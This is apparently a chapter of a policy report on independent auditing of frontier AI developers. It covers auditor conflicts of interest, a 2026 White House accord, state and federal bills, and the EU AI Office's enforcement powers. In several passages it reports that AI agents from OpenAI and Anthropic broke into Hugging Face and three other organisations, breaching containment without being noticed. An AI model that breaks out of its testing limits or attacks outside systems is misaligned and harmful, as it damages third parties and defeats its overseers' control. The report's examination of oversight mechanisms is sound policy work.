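METR takes no money from the developers it examines. Commercial auditors have to charge the companies they examine, and most plans for outside checks on AI now rely on them or on private verifiers who would also charge for their work. If a company both chooses and pays its examiner, the examiner has a reason to please it. An examiner that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and it knows this without being threatened. A company that fears a harsh report can also look for a more lenient examiner.

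In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved false accounts. Whether auditors paid by their clients have a commercial reason to be strict depends on why the client wants an audit. The usual defence of the arrangement is that auditors known for leniency should lose business, because an audit is worth buying only if people trust the auditor. This applies to a developer trying to reassure a sceptical public, but one that only has to meet a legal requirement may prefer the cheapest or friendliest auditor the law will accept.

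### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives change what auditors report comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of changes:

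- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst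 polluters.

Nuclear inquiries could not produce evidence like this, because they could not compare the same examiners under two sets of incentives. But every plant in the treatment group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. Nor does it prove that a central fund is enough, since the auditors may have become honest largely because someone was checking their work.

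An emission reading also has a true value that another engineer can measure. Some AI test results can be checked in a similar way. For example, a second team can repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, provided it gets the same version and settings. But whether a company's safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low is a judgement, and two honest auditors could disagree about it. It would be hard to pay auditors for the accuracy of such judgements when nobody can establish the right answer.

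Nobody has run a similar trial on AI evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a simulation with six AI companies, one evaluator and 51 groups of customers, in which leaderboard scores drive the market and no company can enter or leave. One small comparison included an evaluator with conflicts of interest, which charged companies for each submission and sold them early access. This affected market concentration in opposite directions depending on whether fixed rules or language models made the companies' decisions. The paper presents the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. Because the simulation concerns public benchmarks, it provides little evidence about safety audits.

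### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls, bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports. According to the text, these steps might later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the signatories announced no way of enforcing it.

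The companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They are to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start before the standards they are supposed to check have to be in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The committees may well meet before any audit is complete.

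Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, no public body licenses the auditors, and their reports go to the company's directors. A committee of independent directors could still be useful, especially if it hired the auditor. Since the Enron scandal, US law has required such committees to hire the auditors who check listed companies' accounts, so that managers don't pick the people who check their work.

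Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Some companies that had promised less before have at least now committed to outside examination, and a missed deadline will be easy to notice.

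### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic had already chosen several evaluators when it agreed to the December deadline. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with external "auditors or evaluators", and names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators working with the company. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. On this reading, a company could meet the pledge with either an unpaid nonprofit or a commercial contractor, though the two have quite different incentives.

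Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's side of the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, twenty times the regular budget of the US government's testing centre.

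Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture easily meets part of this standard, because it has revenue of about $70 billion a year and could withstand losing Anthropic as a client far better than a small testing firm could. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. A finding that Claude was unsafe would embarrass the part of Accenture that helps clients adopt it. After Enron, Congress restricted a similar mix of roles by barring accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audited.

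Accenture's staff see how ordinary businesses use AI, so they may notice failures that specialists in catastrophic risk would overlook. It is too early to find any bias in their work. Anthropic admits that the field has no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Until those exist, Anthropic and the evaluators it has picked will have to work out the terms between themselves.

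### State laws and the federal bill

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires yearly audits of how large frontier developers handle catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the frontier companies, but that the law names no authority to designate them, so developers will presumably find their own. Because the developers will also pay the fees, the auditors' independence will depend largely on how "financially independent" is interpreted. The term could rule out auditors who own shares in a developer and still allow one who gets most of their income from it.

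By contrast, California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state's Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organisations (IVOs) that show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that SB 813 failed, but it describes a version in which the attorney general accredited the private bodies, and developers who met those bodies' standards gained protection from lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues list the bill as enacted and mention no such protection.

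Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot scheme. A company that passes verification can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to prefer a lenient verifier.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed through the Commerce Department. The IVOs would assess the developers every six months and report to federal overseers. An earlier draft from June would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Some protection may be needed for anyone to take on the work, but it would remove one of the few penalties for carelessness.

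| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Who chooses and pays the examiner? | Who licenses the examiner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, but six companies have pledged to | The company | Nobody |
| Anthropic and Accenture | No | Anthropic chose Accenture, and both are investing | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Apparently the developer | Nobody named in the law |
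| California SB 813 | No | A developer that wants verification | Government Operations Agency |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | The developer | Commerce Department |

The main argument for the federal bill is that the public now learns about failures only when companies disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, cite Anthropic, which searched its records after the Hugging Face attack and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Freedman and Hadfield also expect that a legal requirement would create a market that draws engineers and security researchers away from the developers, which would narrow the expertise gap. Both have a stake in the idea, since Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, and Hadfield helped develop the theory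 behind them.

A licence would let the government remove a verifier that approved everything. But the bill would give this power to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. The department could favour lenient verifiers without changing any of their findings. A White House that disliked a developer could also put pressure on the verifiers that had cleared it, and the removal of Collin Burns from the testing centre suggests this is a real risk. The bill is unlikely to pass for now because Trump opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball.

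### What follows a bad finding

Most of these arrangements require little action after a bad report. Under the accord, the board committee reads the report and the company decides what to do. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, whatever Accenture finds. Verification is voluntary under California's law, so a bad report there can't lead to much. Illinois requires developers to undergo the audit, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but their comparison of the laws lists no penalty for doing badly in it.

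Anthropic has also proposed a draft federal bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has good reason to want a high threshold after the government forced two of its models offline in June. But under this bill, the government could not act just because an auditor found that a company's monitoring barely works. The auditor would also have to show that a disaster was imminent, which NISA's inspectors could not have done at Fukushima Daiichi in 2010, the year before the accident.

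Publication would put some pressure on a company even without a legal penalty. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and to the body that designates IVOs, and passing it to a regulator or court if the company needs to correct something. The public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. They also want evaluators to record their plan before testing begins, and to be free to conclude that the company did not supply enough evidence. Without that freedom, a company could avoid a bad result by withholding the evidence for it.

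### Pooled fees

The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is to collect money from all the developers and let someone else hire the verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund with an independent administrator. If a company disputed a technical finding, the administrator would choose another verifier who had no part in the original work, and a protected reserve would pay for the review. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that a company's complaint would trigger the review. A company has no reason to complain about a report that is too favourable, so the administrator would also need to order some reviews at random.

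Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors able to take standard measurements, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine the half-dozen leading AI developers. An evaluator drawn at random might be an expert in hacking who knows nothing about biology. Developers would also object to giving whichever evaluator was drawn access to their systems, and a new team would have to learn how the company works. An administrator could instead choose from a shortlist of suitable evaluators without giving the company a say.

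A fund would do little to change the outlook that many evaluators share with developers. The fund's administrator would also still face pressure, because the companies that pay into it can lobby over how much they owe and how the money is spent.

### A board to audit the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or bar them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a similar nonprofit for AI. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could strip auditors of accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote outside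 assessments, so they have practical knowledge of this work and an interest in expanding it.

The accounting board left the basic conflict of interest in place, since listed companies still pay their own auditors. Its inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023. That figure overstates how bad auditing is in general, because the inspectors concentrate on risky audits, but two decades of oversight have not solved the problem. Without the board, though, nobody would know about these failures. The board is also exposed to politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its members, pushed out the board's chair in 2021 and again in 2025, both times after the presidency changed hands.

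Inspecting auditors works best when people agree on what a good audit involves. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically feasible. An AI oversight board could therefore punish an auditor for skipping an agreed step or hiding a conflict of interest, but it couldn't fairly punish one for missing a deception nobody knows how to detect. The regulator at Hamaoka had no financial tie to Chubu Electric, yet it missed the falsified earthquake data for years.

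### Insurers who bear the loss

AI Frontiers argues for making developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also stands to lose money. An auditor can satisfy its client with a lenient report, but an insurer that examined a developer too leniently would charge too little and lose money on later claims. The insurer would also have reason to demand improvements before renewing the policy.

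Insurance should work best as a check on safety when harms are frequent and fairly small, because insurers can learn from claims. An insurer has less incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because it never pays more than the policy's limit and may go bankrupt before reaching it. In 1957 private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per nuclear reactor, so Congress made the government responsible for up to $500 million more and capped liability at the total. Beyond that cap, neither the insurer nor the plant's owner had a financial reason to care how much worse an accident might get.

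Insurers also pay only for damage that somebody can successfully sue over, and it is still unclear when a developer is liable for what its agents do. They cannot yet price the risk well either. Freedman and Hadfield note that insurers have no trusted outside assessments of catastrophic AI risk, and expect IVOs to provide them. Insurance would then depend on the verifiers it is supposed to replace, although an insurer could at least hire them itself and would want them to be strict.

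### An industry body

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by its members' fees, writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. An AI version could pay engineers more than a government agency can and update its tests without waiting for a legislature. A developer couldn't dismiss this body after an unfavourable report, as it could dismiss an auditor.

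However, much of FINRA's strength comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business, and the SEC must approve FINRA's rules. INPO, the nuclear operators' inspectorate, was likewise backed by the NRC. An AI body founded on the current accord would have neither compulsory membership nor a regulator above it, and its strictest members could resent the others or leave. FINRA has also had failures. It and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering his fraud, though the advisory business at the centre of the fraud was outside their jurisdiction.

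With so few leading developers, two or three companies could also dominate the writing of the rules. They might set standards that suited their own methods, or require tests so expensive that a start-up could not afford to enter the market. Stigler described this kind of capture. The public might not notice it, because rules that keep out competitors can look much like strict safety standards.

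## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can order a developer to give it access to a model, while the other evaluators mostly have to ask. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers have had to follow the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

### What the office can make a developer do

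The Commission can demand information from a developer. If the answers are inadequate, or if it receives a warning of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing it access as well as for breaking the safety rules. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

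Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the source code, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. METR's staff got some of this access at Anthropic and OpenAI, but only on the companies' terms, whereas the Commission's order specifies the access and the deadline.

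In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the law and there is a risk of serious damage. The office still has to find a reason to step in, so this is not an approval regime.

These powers give developers more to gain from a friendly AI Office than from a friendly METR. If a developer under scrutiny promises to address a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare that no further action is needed, much as it does in competition cases. Having a weak promise accepted would help the developer far more than a mild test report from METR.

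### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those that could do serious harm across the EU, but it doesn't specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, and Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

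Signatories to the Code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks in addition to their own tests, and must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It may also skip it if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

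The first exception is fairly narrow, because a model that scores higher than its predecessor on dangerous abilities would not normally qualify. The second is more worrying, because a developer might try and fail to find an evaluator, or might not try very hard. Christoph describes the pool of people able to assess frontier models as even thinner than the office's own staff.

The developer also picks the evaluator, as it apparently will under the Illinois audit law. The AI Office is trying to limit the potential damage by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 where the office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The office wants evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational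 influence. The standard is sensible, but the stricter it is, the fewer evaluators will meet it, and the easier it will be for developers to claim that they couldn't find one.

### Who shaped the Code

The Commission and the member states have endorsed the Code as "developed by independent experts", in the words of *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, an announcement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, wrote it, with comments from about a thousand participants. But two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that developers had received privileged access. The chairs met developers in separate workshops, while most other participants were limited to larger meetings and an online tool for posting questions and voting on them. The groups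 also objected that the consultancies the Commission had hired to help run the process had commercial interests in AI.

The Commission had announced the workshops in advance. It explained that developers were the ones who would have to apply the Code, and promised to share minutes with the other participants. That is a reasonable answer, since rules about testing are likely to be unworkable if nobody consults the testers, but it doesn't explain why groups representing the public should not have had similar meetings.

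The critics can also point out that an early draft of the Code listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, and a later draft made it optional. Companies were openly lobbying for a lighter Code at the time. This evidence meets more of Carpenter and Moss's requirements than most of the evidence about AI evaluators does, but it doesn't show that the lobbying caused the change. The drafters may have wanted to confine the Code to dangers specific to the most advanced models. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that at least one large developer did not get what it wanted.

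The Code may also subtly influence how the office thinks about risk. Under the Code, each signatory defines its own risk levels and justifies where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, much as companies already did in their voluntary safety policies. The office can reject a developer's line, but it starts from the developer's document. METR was in a similar position when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's own threshold.

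### The office's second job

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital technology, and itself promotes European AI. It organised the Apply AI Summit in November 2026, the last event of a month showcasing AI in Europe, according to the European Commission's *European AI Innovation Month*. It has also invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of publicly supported innovation centres. Its political head, Henna Virkkunen, is in charge of enforcement and also launched the EU's strategy for getting industry to use more AI. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, she gave the larger aim as "making the EU a true AI Continent".

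The office therefore both promotes and regulates AI, much as the old US Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. The conflict between these roles is reduced because the office mostly promotes European firms, while most of the developers it regulates are American. Mistral, which is French, is the obvious exception, and the office's treatment of it could show whether promotion affects regulation. There is no evidence so far that promotion has softened a decision, but the office has made very few decisions.

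Pressure from Washington may matter more. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. The AI Office is not legally independent of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. If the Commission dropped a strong case against OpenAI to avoid tariffs, the public would lose protection even though OpenAI had not captured anyone.

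### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The office prefers to begin with private talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice, and says the office may turn to its formal powers where talks are not enough. Engineers may well be franker in a conversation than in a legal reply, but outsiders cannot tell what the office asked for or what it settled for.

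Virkkunen confirmed the first formal requests by early September. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. So a developer can apparently avoid a formal request by cooperating, or seeming to cooperate, in private.

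In October, the EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents, OpenAI's at Hugging Face and Anthropic's at three other organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

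This is a much broader inquiry than OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to make. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives it a false or misleading answer, whereas a developer that misled METR would mainly risk its reputation.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". After opening an investigation, the Commission would still have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it could impose a fine. When it began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months, but Christoph notes that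 none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The companies may also have a good legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources described the likely counter-argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

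Whether the exemption applies could depend on which models were involved. It is weaker for a model that was already on sale when it escaped, because the developer already had a continuing duty to assess its risks. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. An attack on a real company's servers seems to fit that description, although the phrase was written for planned trials.

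Virkkunen has insisted that the existing rules are perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the lawyers are right, she is wrong about an important class of cases. The office would have strong powers over models on the European market but much weaker ones over the unreleased models that developers use internally, which are often their most capable. It would probably also have little power over a model sold only in the United States, such as the one Britain's AISI could not get in September.

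It is too early to call the office either captured or tough. It rejected the documents that two of the most powerful developers had volunteered, less than three months after it gained the power to demand more. A captured office would probably have accepted them. But the break-ins had made headlines around the world, so doing nothing would have embarrassed the office.

### Forty specialists

Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Both teams are much smaller than AISI's technical staff. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which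 depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The office can get help from elsewhere in the EU. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre have been testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). In 2025 the Commission also put out a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to help it assess dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

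A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts advises the office. If a simple majority of them vote to warn of a systemic risk, the Commission can use its powers based on that warning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission doesn't have to act, but an official who wanted to ignore the problem would also have to ignore the panel's warning.

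The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists mostly academics. It also lists Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research; and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, so anyone can check for conflicts. These three are among the best-qualified people available, but they come from the same small community that supplies the nonprofit evaluators, so the EU may be checking the evaluators' conclusions with people who helped to reach them.

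When the Commission hires an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, but it does not have to reject the expert because of one. Banning everyone with such a contract could rule out many of the people who know how to do the work. There is little public evidence about how many of the office's own staff come from developers or leave to join them. EU officials must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

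The law can give the office access to a developer's systems, but the office also needs people who know where to look. Access to a model's weights is little use without engineers who can run the model and bring out its full abilities. Japan's NRA had the legal power to demand Chubu Electric's original records, but did not ask for them until it received a tip.

A legal order also cannot produce information that the developer doesn't have. The Commission asked for every breach of containment, but Anthropic had overlooked its own three breaches for months. Either company could answer the Commission honestly and still leave out a breach that nobody had noticed. To find such breaches, the office would need people who could search the logs themselves.
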